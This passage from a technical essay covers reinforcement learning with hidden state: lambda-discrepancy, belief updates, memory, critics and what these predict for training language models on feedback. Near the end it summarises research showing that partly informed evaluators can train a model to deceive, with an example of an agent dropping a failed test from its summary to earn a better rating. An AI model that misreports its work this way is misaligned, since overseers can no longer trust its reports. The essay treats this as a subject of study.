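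The mathematics describes the average update and does not prove that a real run will converge to that update's resting point. At λ = 0.9, the PPO runs ended with higher costs than the theory predicts. In three of the five runs with fixed noise, k rose towards the predicted value, became unstable and then fell to about zero, which the theory does not explain. The theory also does not predict how long training takes. At λ = 0.95 the resting point is still at k = 17.7, but runs move away from the best controller so slowly that 10 million steps did not show where they would end. The deep learning evidence comes from one family of environments, one algorithm and one main implementation.

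### Using the disagreement to detect hidden state

If the policy is fixed and the learner sees the full state, its value estimates converge to the same values at every λ, but hidden state can make them differ. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to test for aliasing.

In Sutton's six-state example, the estimates for observations 2 and 3 are both 0.9 with λ = 0. With λ = 1 they are 1.8 and 0, the correct values. A learner can calculate both sets of estimates from its own experience, without knowing what the hidden states are or how many there are.

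Allen and colleagues call the size of the difference the λ-discrepancy. One version is

Λ = √ average of [Qλ₁(X, a) − Qλ₂(X, a)]²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are two different values of λ, and the average covers the observations and actions that occur under the policy. Sutton's example has no actions, so we can use the values of the observations instead. An episode passes through three observations before the end, and the estimates differ by 0.9 at one of them. Λ is therefore √(0.81/3), or about 0.52.

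Allen and colleagues proved that if Λ is above zero for even one memoryless policy, it is above zero for almost every policy, meaning that a randomly chosen policy has zero probability of being an exception. In the two-state task with R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a learner that takes A 90% of the time has a Λ of about 0.43 between λ = 0 and λ = 1. An even mixture is an exception, because both actions are then worth zero at either λ, so Λ is zero. This exception matters because a softmax learner settles there, and a test at that point would miss the aliasing. Slightly changing the action probabilities would reveal it.

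In some tasks, Λ is zero for every policy even though important information is missing. Allen and colleagues built one called Parity Check, in which the learner sees two colours in turn and then must go up or down depending on whether they belong to the same colour family. Successes and failures balance exactly, so every observation has an expected return of zero at any λ. Adding one bit of memory with random update rules nearly always breaks this balance and makes Λ positive.

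More aliasing also tends to produce a larger Λ. Allen and colleagues showed this in a T-shaped maze where the colour of the first square shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. They gradually replaced perfect observations with ones that made the corridor squares, the two possible junctions, or both look the same. Λ started at zero and rose as aliasing increased.

### Training a memory to reduce the disagreement

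A high Λ shows that the observations are missing something, but not what the learner should remember. Allen and colleagues therefore gave the learner an adjustable memory and trained it to reduce Λ. If the current observation and the memory together predict the future as well as the whole history does, the estimates at different values of λ agree.

They first tried this on several small, well-known POMDPs, where they could calculate Λ exactly. For each task, they generated random policies, chose the one with the largest Λ, and adjusted the memory to reduce that value. A policy-gradient learner then earned more reward with the resulting memory than without it. On Parity Check, the learner did better than random actions only when it had the trained memory.

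For larger tasks, Allen and colleagues used PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. They trained two value estimates, each with a different λ, and added the average squared difference between them to the training loss. This trains the network to retain information that brings the two estimates into agreement.

The experiments compared this agent with ordinary recurrent PPO and with PPO without memory, using 30 runs on each of four tasks. In Battleship, the agent must remember its earlier shots. In a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, it must track its position and the remaining dots. The other two tasks were versions of RockSample, where the agent has noisy sensors and must remember which rocks it has sampled. The added term led to faster learning and higher final reward on all four tasks. In the larger RockSample task, the other agents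 quickly learned to leave immediately for a reward of 10 and never improved.

Learning a second value estimate was not enough by itself. When Allen and colleagues searched for good settings, agents that learned both estimates without the added term never came out best. The best pairs of λ were far apart, with values close to 0 or 1, as the theory suggests. On the small POMDPs, ordinary recurrent PPO was already almost optimal, so the added term could improve little.

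The proofs apply to estimates that have converged under a fixed policy. During training, the policy keeps changing and the estimates are still inaccurate, so part of the measured difference may come from something other than hidden state. The results on the four large tasks show that the difference can still be a useful training signal.

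## Restoring the missing state with memory and beliefs

If a learner can predict the future as well from its memory as from its whole history, nothing relevant is missing from its input, and the usual guarantees for a visible state apply again. The belief state, the probability of each hidden state given all past observations and actions, is a memory of this kind.

### Updating a belief

Let b(s) be the current probability of state s. Suppose the learner takes action a and then observes X. Before taking the observation into account, the probability that the environment is now in state s′ is

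p(s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. Bayes' rule then multiplies this by the probability of seeing X in that state, and divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1:

b′(s′) = P(X | s′) p(s′) / Σ P(X | s″) p(s″)

Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, illustrate the belief update with a row of four squares numbered 0 to 3. The goal is square 2, and the learner observes only whether it is on that square. After reaching the goal, it lands at random on one of the other three squares. It can move left or right, and it stays put if it moves into a wall.

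| What has happened | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 (goal) | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just left the goal | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Moved right, no goal | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Moved right again, no goal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each failure to reach the goal rules out one square. After two failures the learner must be on square 3, so it moves left.

### Why behaviour drops out of the values

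The expected reward for an action is Σ b(s)R(s, a), which depends only on the belief and the action. So does the probability of each next observation, and the update rule then gives the next belief. Earlier history adds nothing to these predictions, so the POMDP has become an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs:

V\*(b) = max_a [ Σ b(s)R(s, a) + γ Σ P(X | b, a) V\*(b′) ]

The argument that Q\* is unique also applies here, so this equation has exactly one solution. At any belief, the best single action does at least as well as any mixture of actions, so some deterministic policy is again optimal. Cassandra and colleagues note that this policy is also optimal in the original POMDP.

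The behaviour policy does not appear in the equation, although it affects the occupancy weights. The probability that a particular history occurs and ends in state s is a product with one factor for each transition, each observation and each of the learner's choices. The learner chose its actions without seeing the state, so the factors for its choices are the same for every s and cancel when Bayes' rule divides by the total. An occupancy weight averages the beliefs from all the histories that end in the same observation. Behaviour changes how common each of those histories is, and so changes the average.

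In the two-state task, action A always leads to the second state and B always leads to the first, so the belief is certain after one action. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, a learner that knows the state can earn 1 at every step, for a return of 10. If both starting states are equally likely, the first action earns 0 on average and the later rewards are worth 0.9 × 10, so the expected return is 9.

The learner does not have to calculate any probabilities to achieve this. It only has to remember its last action, which gives Q-learning a table with four entries:

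| Last action | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 8 |

These values are the same for every behaviour policy that keeps trying both actions. An ε-greedy learner therefore settles on alternating.

Memory can also stop oscillation when the best policy doesn't need memory. In the four-state loop from Perkins and Pendrith, always taking action 0 is best, but the learner confuses the good end state with the bad one. The good one always follows the middle state and the bad one always follows the start, so remembering the previous observation separates them. With γ = 0.9, action 0 is then worth 2.99 at the start. Action 1 gives a reward of 0.1 immediately and −1 a step later, before the learner returns to the start, so it is worth 0.1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 2.99 = 1.62. Neither value depends on what the learner usually does, so the learner stops oscillating.

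### The cost of exact beliefs

Even with two hidden states, the belief can be any number between 0 and 1, so a table cannot have an entry for each one. Planning algorithms use the fact that the value of a fixed plan is the average of its returns from each hidden state, weighted by the belief, so it changes linearly with the belief. In the two-state task, let b be the probability of the first state. Starting with A and then alternating is worth 8 + 2b, and starting with B is worth 10 − 2b. The optimal value is the higher of the two, and the lines cross at b = 1/2, with a value of 9.

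Cassandra and colleagues used this in their Witness algorithm, which stores each plan as a list of returns, one per hidden state. The algorithm searches for a belief at which some other plan would do better than every stored one. If it finds one, it adds the best plan for that belief and searches again. Otherwise the set is complete, to within a small tolerance, and the algorithm moves on to plans that are one step longer.

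The number of plans needed can grow exponentially. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best policy for a finite number of steps is PSPACE-complete. The class PSPACE contains every problem in NP and probably much harder ones. The largest problem that Cassandra and colleagues tried had 23 states, 4 actions and 11 observations, and took just under half an hour.

The resulting policy can be much simpler than the calculation behind it. The policy for the 23-state problem could be written as a graph with four nodes. Each node specifies an action, and the next observation determines the next node, so the agent only has to remember the current node. In a grid of 16 squares where every square except the goal looks the same, two nodes are enough, one for moving down and one for moving right.

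Exact planning also requires a complete model of the environment, which a reinforcement learner normally lacks. *Divide-and-Remember* (2026) points out that even with a model, the size of the belief grows with the number of states, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. According to *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), deep reinforcement learning instead summarises the history in a learned vector because exact beliefs require too much computation.

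### How long a window needs to be

The simplest approximation is the finite window described earlier, which keeps the last N steps. It works better the sooner old information becomes irrelevant in the environment.

Imagine two observers who start with different beliefs and then see the same actions and observations. If their beliefs grow closer together, the filter is said to be stable, and a long window can replace the full history. Kara and Yüksel used a condition for this based on two measures of overlap. To calculate the first, take two states and one action, and add up the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible next state. The lowest total over all pairs of states and all actions is δ(T). The second, δ(O), is the lowest total for the probabilities of observations in two different states. At each step, the expected difference between the observers is multiplied by at most

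α = [1 − δ(T)][2 − δ(O)]

If α is below 1, and a few technical conditions hold, the learned policy's expected discounted cost exceeds the optimum by at most

4Cα^N / (1 − γ)²

where C is the largest cost of a single step. In the two-state task, each action leads to the same next state from both states, so δ(T) = 1 and α = 0. The bound is zero for N = 1, which agrees with the table above.

The bound is much weaker in one of Kara and Yüksel's examples, where a machine has two states and the learner reads the state correctly 70% of the time. The overlaps are 0.5 for transitions and 0.6 for observations, so α = 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.7. With γ = 0.8 and C = 4, the bound is 400 × 0.7^N. No policy's discounted cost can exceed 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20, so the bound isn't useful until N = 9. At that length there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, possible windows. The data needed to learn accurate values also grows exponentially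 with N.

Shorter windows may work well anyway, and an α above 1 is not evidence that a window will fail. In two other examples α was above 1, so the bound did not apply, but the loss still fell as the window grew. The condition also gets harder to satisfy as observations become more informative. If they reveal the state perfectly, δ(O) is 0 and α can be as high as 2, even though the learner then needs no memory.

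The theorem does not cover a learner that acts on its own changing estimates. But if everything before the window has little effect on the belief, a change in behaviour should have little effect on the estimates. Any remaining switching should then be mostly between actions of nearly equal value.

### Memory that the learner controls

A window is wasteful when the learner needs one fact from long ago. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, gives the learner bits that it can set and clear, and adds these bits to its observation. The main example is a cart that must collect a load at one end of a track and deliver it to the other. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, so the places in between look the same in both directions. One bit solves this if the learner sets it at the unloading point and clears it at the loading point.

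Memory bits make the learning problem larger. If each bit has its own action, a learner with four ordinary actions and three bits has seven actions, but changing a bit takes a step. If the learner can rewrite all its bits while taking an ordinary action, it loses no time but has 4 × 2³ = 32 actions. Peshkin and colleagues used separate actions for setting and clearing a single bit.

Unlike windows and exact beliefs, a memory bit can also change meaning during learning, because its meaning depends on when the learner sets it. Until the learner settles on how to use the bit, the same observation and bit can stand for different mixtures of hidden states, so the feedback between behaviour and value estimates can continue. Peshkin and colleagues describe the task as learning a memoryless policy in a "highly non-Markovian domain", and Sarsa(λ) worked best with λ = 1 on their harder problems.

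Peshkin and colleagues compared Sarsa(1) with VAPS(1), a policy-gradient method that stores its parameters in a table like Q-learning's. On a track with five locations, both methods usually reached the shortest possible trip of nine steps, although some runs later moved away from that solution. They then added a second loading point where picking up a load led to a penalty. On this version, VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but Sarsa(1) did not.

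The difference came from how the algorithms assign blame. After an exploratory visit to the wrong loading point, Sarsa(1) lowers the estimates for all the actions on the trip. VAPS(1) adjusts each action in proportion to

number of times taken − number of times expected

If the learner has one opportunity to take an action and takes it, the difference is 0.95 for an action with a 5% probability and 0.05 for an action with a 95% probability. The usual actions therefore receive little of the blame.

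### Recurrent networks and transformers

In *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026) tested recurrent networks on simulated cancer treatment. The learner chooses drug doses to shrink a tumour while preserving normal cells. In the partially observable version, it cannot see the number of normal cells, and its other readings are noisy. The table gives the average final return and standard deviation over ten runs.

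| Learner | Full observation | Partial observation |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with recurrent memory | 388.8 ± 4.6 | 380.4 ± 12.2 |
| PPO with recurrent memory | Not tested | 308.4 ± 37.0 |
| TD3 without memory | 367.7 ± 7.2 | −49.8 ± 252.2 |
| SAC without memory | 348.0 ± 4.4 | −154.1 ± 219.7 |

TD3 and SAC are actor-critic methods for continuous actions. Without memory, their performance under partial observation oscillated during training, and they often lost earlier gains. Memory made little difference when the learner had full observations, so its benefit under partial observation does not come simply from a better network. But the experiment does not show that feedback between behaviour and occupancy weights caused the oscillation. The partially observable version also added noise to the patient's dynamics, and Kiram and colleagues did not freeze the behaviour policy or measure how well the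 best memoryless policy could do.

The recurrent part of the network may not need training. Wang, He and Jin (2026), in *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, left the recurrent weights at their random initial values and trained only the layers that use the recurrent part's output. In one of their designs, each unit multiplies its previous value by a fixed factor and adds a weighted input. If the factor is 0.99, an input still has 37% of its original strength after 100 steps. Inputs fade at different rates in different units, so later layers can learn to recover the information they need.

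These frozen networks could recall information over hundreds of steps and matched trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. In a deep Q-learning agent, freezing cut the trainable parameters from about 1.12 million to 0.33 million. A frozen memory also processes a given history the same way throughout training, unlike a bit whose use the learner has to discover. However, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which frozen random networks failed on tasks that required counting.

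Transformers, which can look back directly at earlier inputs, have not been clearly better than recurrent networks in this setting. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compared several kinds of memory on five Atari games. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a standard recurrent design, gave the best results, while transformers scored slightly lower and took longer to run. The paper notes that more tuning might change the ranking, and that the learner looked back only 160 steps.

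*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) tested agents that must handle new tasks without further training. On a simulated walking robot, replacing the agent's gated recurrent units, a standard memory design, with a transformer always lowered performance. When both main parts of the agent used other kinds of memory, training collapsed. These comparisons each involve one family of agents, so they do not establish a general ranking of memory designs.

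### Actions that gather information

Sometimes the learner has to act to obtain the missing information. In a problem described by Cassandra and colleagues, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a large reward is behind the other. The learner can open a door or take a small penalty to listen. Listening correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. If both doors start out equally likely, hearing the tiger on the left once raises the probability that it is on the left to 85%, and hearing it there again raises it to 97%. Hearing it once on each side brings the probability back to 50%. The optimal policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the side where it was heard less.

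A planner that works with beliefs needs no special rule for gathering information, because actions such as listening lead to more certain beliefs, which have higher values. A common shortcut is to compute optimal values as if the state were visible, then average them according to the current belief. This amounts to assuming that the state will become visible after one more step, so the shortcut assigns no value to the information an action provides.

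Crook tested whether learners without a model could discover useful ways to look around. In the maze where the best memoryless policy needs 416 moves, the learner could now look in one of eight directions for the same penalty as a move. Each look revealed three more squares, and the extra information disappeared when the learner moved.

With Sarsa(λ), 92 of 100 runs with one group of settings and 96 with another reached the goal from every starting square. Their successful policies averaged 407.3 and 409.8 moves, and some needed only 404, the minimum for a learner that knows its exact position. But these counts exclude looks. With the second group of settings, the 38 policies that achieved 404 moves also used an average of 30 looks, for a total of 434 actions, which is more than the 416 of a learner that never looks. The policy with the fewest total actions that Crook found used 406 moves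 and 8 looks, or 414 actions, only two fewer than never looking.

Reducing the penalty for looking creates another problem, because the learner may then keep looking and never move. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 0.8 for looking at every step adds up to a discounted total of 8, which can be less than the total penalty for reaching the goal from a distant square.

The benefit is larger when no deterministic memoryless policy can reach the goal from every square. Littman showed that one bit of memory made a successful policy possible in one such maze, designed by McCallum. Crook found a successful policy for the same maze by letting the learner request its exact position in exchange for a penalty. In a wider comparison on randomly generated mazes, looking around and one bit of memory worked about equally well. U-Tree, an algorithm designed to identify which parts of its history matter, did poorly.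 It often distinguished ten times as many situations as there were states before it ran out of memory or finished training.

### Critics that see the state during training

The full state is available in a simulator even when the finished system will not observe it. An actor-critic method can use the full state by giving it to the critic, while the actor, which chooses the actions, receives only the observations that the finished system will have. The critic is not needed after training.

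Perkins's short task has two end states that look the same, but such a critic can value them separately, at +1 and −1. With γ = 0.9, it values action 0 at 0.81 and action 1 at −0.9, regardless of what the actor usually does. An ordinary one-step critic would reverse this ranking whenever the actor mostly took action 0.

*A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) analyses actors with a fixed rule for updating their memory. The critic receives both the state and the actor's memory, because the actor's future choices depend on that memory. Together, the state and the memory are enough to predict what happens next under the actor's policy, so bootstrapping introduces no aliasing error.

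A critic that sees only the actor's memory has an extra term in its error bound. The term is 2/(1 − γ) times an average discounted sum of the differences between the probabilities of the hidden states given only that memory and their probabilities given the full history. This term and a similar one in the bound on the actor's performance both disappear when the critic sees the state.

However, giving the critic access to the state can increase another error, the mismatch between the critic's action values and what the actor can match. At an even mixture in the two-state task, a critic that sees the state values the rewarded action at 1 and the other at −1. The actor cannot tell the states apart, so it cannot choose actions according to these values. A critic without the state would value both actions at 0, which the actor can match exactly. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that the mismatch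 can increase even when the better-informed critic stores its values in a table.

A better critic also gives the actor no more information when it acts. A memoryless actor in the two-state task can still do no better than choosing each action half the time. If it always switched to the action with the higher value, it would keep oscillating, because the correct value of deviating once is still higher for whichever action it takes less often. The analysis by Lambrechts and colleagues assumes gradual policy changes, linear functions and enough exploration to cover what the best policy would visit. It also compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that the better-informed critic always performs better. They note that critics of this kind have contributed to several practical successes, including plasma control in a fusion device.

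Copying a policy that has access to the state is riskier. In the tiger problem, a policy that is given the tiger's location never needs to listen, so a learner that copies it will not learn to listen.

### When a longer history does not help

A memory is useful only if it records something related to the missing state. Every observation in the two-state task is the same, so a network that receives only observations cannot infer the state from them, however many it remembers. It needs a record of its actions or rewards.

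Sometimes even the full history contains no information about the missing state. Suppose a coin toss at the start decides which of two final actions will be rewarded, and nothing reveals the result until the learner chooses. Its belief stays at 50%, and it will get less reward than a learner that sees the result. But that belief is correct under any policy, so the missing information does not cause oscillation. Oscillation can return if the learner loses part of its history while the environment carries on. For example, erasing the learner's memory after every action in the two-state task would make it memoryless again.

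Training may also fail to use available information, as when Gözel's PPO agents did hardly any better with 32 past readings than with one. Extra inputs can also make learning less reliable. When agents in Crook's maze had no option to look around, one-step Q-learning found a policy that always reached the goal in 59 of 100 runs, and one-step Sarsa did so in 34. With that option, the counts fell to 3 and 1.

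In the two-state task, unnecessary memory quickly increases the amount to learn. Only the latest action matters, and remembering it alone gives two possible inputs and four deterministic policies. If the learner remembers the last five actions, there are 32 inputs and more than 4 billion policies. With even exploration, each entry in its table then receives one update in 64 instead of one in 4.

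## What this predicts for language models trained on feedback

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its input at each step contains the prompt and everything it has written so far. When developers train the model on feedback, each token counts as an action, so the input already includes the model's recent actions. Including that information stopped the oscillation in the two-state task. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, from either a program that checks the answer or a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people will prefer.

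The earlier examples suggest checking whether the input leaves out a fact that affects the outcome, whether the model's behaviour changes how often that fact holds, whether the policy responds abruptly to changes in the estimates, and whether the estimates rely on bootstrapping. Bootstrapping makes oscillation more likely but is not necessary, since an ε-greedy learner oscillates on Perkins's three-state task even with complete returns.

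### What the input leaves out

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Writing a token adds it to the state, so the model can predict the next state perfectly. In a maths problem with a checkable answer, the reward depends only on the problem and the response. The problem determines the answer, even if the model can't find it, so nothing relevant is missing from the input. A network can still fail to distinguish two different problems, as Young and Sutton's small networks failed to distinguish states, but a better network could tell them apart.

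A beginner and a specialist can type the same question but prefer different answers, and no network can infer from the question alone which of them is asking.

Agents that work over many turns, using tools or exploring a simulated world, can also lose information when their history is shortened. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), the agent's input contains the task description, the current observation and only the last k pairs of observations and actions. *BiPACE* (2026) treats what the agent can see as the state and allows the history to be summarized. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds every action and its result to the chat history. All three papers describe the task as a POMDP, but only a shortened history can omit the agent's own earlier actions.

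### Whether behaviour changes the hidden mix

If the training prompts come from a fixed collection, whether the user is a beginner or a specialist is settled before the model writes its first token, so the occupancy weights stay fixed. The model does affect which partial responses it has to continue, but its input includes them in full.

An agent with a shortened history is closer to the earlier examples. Suppose it saves a file in one of two folders and has to find it twenty steps later, when its input covers only the last five steps. The chance that the file is in a given folder depends on where the agent usually saves. The mix of hidden states behind a given input can also change between rounds of training, if developers retrain a model on the reactions of people who used the previous version.

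### How abruptly the policy responds

A language model picks each token from a softmax over its scores for the possible tokens, and training usually adjusts those scores in small steps. PPO, the actor-critic method that Gözel tested, also limits each round of updates. With a common setting of 0.2, its objective gives no further credit for raising a token's probability once that probability is 20% higher than when the model generated the data. An ε-greedy learner can switch its behaviour almost completely after one update, while PPO normally needs many.

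Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between pairs of responses, either through a reward model or directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Both approaches usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, and the weight of this penalty determines how much the comparisons change the model.

Suppose the reference model gives plain and technical answers equally often, and a share s of people prefer the plain one. With the standard statistical model of comparisons and a penalty of weight w, the best probability p of a plain answer satisfies

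p/(1 − p) = [s/(1 − s)]^(1/w)

If 60% of people prefer plain answers, the model gives plain answers 60% of the time when the penalty weight w is 1, and 98% of the time when w is 0.1. If the share of people who prefer plain answers then drops to 40%, the model with w at 0.1 gives them 2% of the time. A weak penalty therefore makes a fully trained model respond to a change in the majority almost as abruptly as greedy choice does.

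### How much training relies on estimates

PPO uses its critic's estimates to calculate each token's advantage, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. As before, λ sets how much the calculation relies on real reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic to estimate future reward, so it has no bootstrapping error. It generates several responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, usually then dividing by the standard deviation. If two of four responses earn 1 and the others earn 0, the advantages before division are 0.5 for the successful responses and −0.5 for the others. Every token in a response gets the same advantage.

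Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that open-source developers largely abandoned critics after DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with GRPO, performed well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes critic-free methods as the default and adds that a critic is typically a full-sized language model, which doubles the memory needed.

PPO can fail badly on long responses, but missing state does not explain the best-studied case. Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters on competition maths, using the common setting of λ = 0.95. Its responses became much shorter, and it solved only 5.6% of the test problems. They identified two causes:

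- The critic started as a copy of the reward model, which gives low scores to unfinished responses. This inflated the advantages of early tokens and pushed the model towards short answers.
- With λ = 0.95, the reward signal shrinks by 5% per token. A token 100 steps before the end receives about 0.6% of it, so the critic learned mostly from its own estimates.

They first trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy, then kept λ at 1 for the critic and below 1 for the policy. The score rose to 41.9%. Using λ = 1 for the policy as well gave only 29.4%, probably because complete returns make policy updates noisier. The original failure was a steady decline on inputs that contained the full state, so it is evidence of a bootstrapping problem but not of the feedback loop behind aliased oscillation.

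*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, also trains the critic with λ = 1. For the policy, it sets λ = 1 − 1/(0.05l), where l is the length of the response, which gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The full method scored 60 on a competition maths test, compared with 33 when the critic and the policy used the same λ, and 45 when the policy's λ did not vary with length.

Training the critic on complete returns would also help with some kinds of aliasing, as in Perkins's short episodic task, where the good and bad endings look the same. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, and a critic trained on one-step targets then gives the two actions equal values. A critic trained on complete returns learns that the middle state, which only action 0 reaches, is always worth 1, while the two endings share a value below 1 as long as the learner sometimes takes action 1. Action 0 therefore looks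 better whatever the learner usually does, even if the policy learns from one-step targets, but only because the middle state is visible.

Critics may still be unreliable in practice. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that PPO critics can tell responses apart but fail to track how value changes within a response. Gözel's results suggest that no single λ below 1 is safe for every kind of hidden state.

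Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They treated each update as an arrow that should point in the direction that increases reward fastest. If c measures how well the average update points that way, ν measures the noise, and B is the number of responses per update, the expected match is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of noise but cannot raise the match above c. In maths, at about 1,000 responses per update, GRPO began to outperform the most heavily bootstrapped version of PPO and caught up with the two less bootstrapped versions. Swings caused by noise should therefore shrink as the batch grows, but a bias from hidden state should remain.

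Putting these checks together gives different predictions for different kinds of training:

| Training | Is a relevant fact missing? | Does behaviour change the mix? | Is the response abrupt? | Does it bootstrap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, single responses | Not in checkable maths; often with human judges | Not with fixed prompts | Usually not | If λ is below 1 |
| GRPO, single responses | Same as PPO | Not with fixed prompts | Usually not | No |
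| Preference optimisation on fixed comparisons | Often | No | If the penalty is weak | Not in DPO |
| Multi-turn agents | Often, with a shortened history | Yes | Usually not | Depends on the algorithm |
| Repeated retraining on users' reactions | Often | If users react | If each round trains fully | Not needed |

GRPO on single responses should not show oscillation caused by state aliasing. Multi-turn agents with shortened histories are missing some of the state, and the mix of states behind each observation changes as the policy changes. Even so, small policy-gradient steps should more often lead these agents to a stable, possibly poor policy than to oscillation. Oscillation is most likely when models are retrained repeatedly.

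### A constructed case with a fixed mix

Suppose a model explains things in a style x between 0 (plain) and 1 (fully technical). Novices want 0, experts want 1, and a user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from the style they want. The model cannot tell the two groups apart, and 40% of users are experts. Average dissatisfaction is then

0.6x² + 0.4(1 − x)²

Dissatisfaction is lowest at x = 0.4, where it equals 0.24. Retraining on new users from the same population gives x = 0.4 again, whatever style the previous model had. A model whose input identified the user could reduce dissatisfaction to zero. The policy-class gap is therefore 0.24, but the learning gap is zero and x does not oscillate.

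Comparisons can produce a worse compromise because they don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose the only choices are a plain answer and a technical one. Novices are 60% of users and find the plain answer better by 1 point, while experts are the other 40% and find the technical answer better by 5. The technical answer is better on average by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points, but the plain one wins 60% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons only increases confidence in the wrong conclusion.

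*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) uses a connection to voting theory to prove a general result of this kind. Training purely on preferences can leave a model far short of the best one available, even with unlimited, noiseless comparisons collected during training. Too little data therefore can't be the only explanation for such errors.

### Hidden context and partly informed evaluators

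*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, uses the term "hidden context" for information that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input. The user's expertise in the constructed case is an example. They propose estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. This can help detect hidden context and lets developers avoid responses that score well on average but very badly with some people. They also link hidden context to jailbreaks, in which users get a model to ignore its safety training.

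The evaluator's observations can also be incomplete. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Lang and colleagues, analyses training in which people judge a model after seeing only part of what happened. They prove that this can lead to deception, in which the model makes results look better than they are, and to overjustification, in which it spends effort on reassuring the evaluator.

Suppose an agent runs a set of tests and the evaluator reads only its summary. If leaving out a failed test always earns a better rating, training pushes steadily towards leaving it out. The evaluator needs the test results, and adding them to the agent's input would not help because the agent has already seen them. In proof-of-concept experiments, Lang and colleagues improved performance by explicitly modelling what the evaluator could see.

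Both papers concern stable errors. Hidden context and partly informed evaluators change which behavior training rewards, but they cause oscillation only if the missing information also changes in response to the model.

### A constructed case with a mix that reacts

Return to the model with style x, but suppose that users react to the latest version. Experts who get a good technical answer finish their work and leave, while novices who didn't understand it keep coming back. A more technical model is therefore followed by a smaller share of experts:

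share of experts = 0.5 − k(x − 0.5)

The share cannot go below 0 or above 1, and k measures how strongly users react. In each round, developers retrain the model fully on its latest users, so the next style equals the current share of experts. The table starts with a slightly technical style.

| Round | Style if k = 0.5 | Style if k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
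| 2 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1 |

Each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 by −k. If k is below 1, the style settles at 0.5, and if k is above 1, the swings grow until they reach the limits. The fully technical version then serves only novices and the plain one serves only experts, so dissatisfaction is 1 in every round, compared with 0.25 for a model that stays at 0.5.

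Smaller updates can stop the swings. If each round moves the style only halfway to its new target, the distance from 0.5 is multiplied by 1 − (1 + k)/2. For k = 1.5 this is −0.25, so the model settles quickly. Telling the model who is asking also stops the swings, because it can then give novices plain answers and experts technical ones, regardless of how many of each there are.

A weak penalty in preference optimisation makes swings easier to start. Suppose that raising the probability of a plain answer by 1 percentage point lowers the share of people who prefer plain answers by k points. Near an even split, each full retraining multiplies any deviation by −k/w, where w is the penalty weight. With w = 0.1, a k just above 0.1 is enough to keep the model switching.

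The direction of the reaction matters as much as its strength. If a technical style attracts experts, k is negative and the deviation keeps the same sign every round, so the style does not swing from side to side. It still returns to 0.5 if the reaction is weak, but drifts to one extreme if k is below −1. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourite outputs, the next model trains on those, and users' tastes drift towards what the model produces. Without outside data, a type of output with a large enough initial advantage eventually takes over completely. With enough outside data in every round, the system settles at a single equilibrium, whatever its starting point.

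### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of models that change the data they later train on. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back. This is the fixed-point idea applied to predictions instead of action values.

Their simplest example has no such point. A model predicts a number θ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although the best constant prediction is 1/2. As with ε-greedy choice, the response is discontinuous at the point where the model could have settled.

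Perdomo and colleagues proved that full retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

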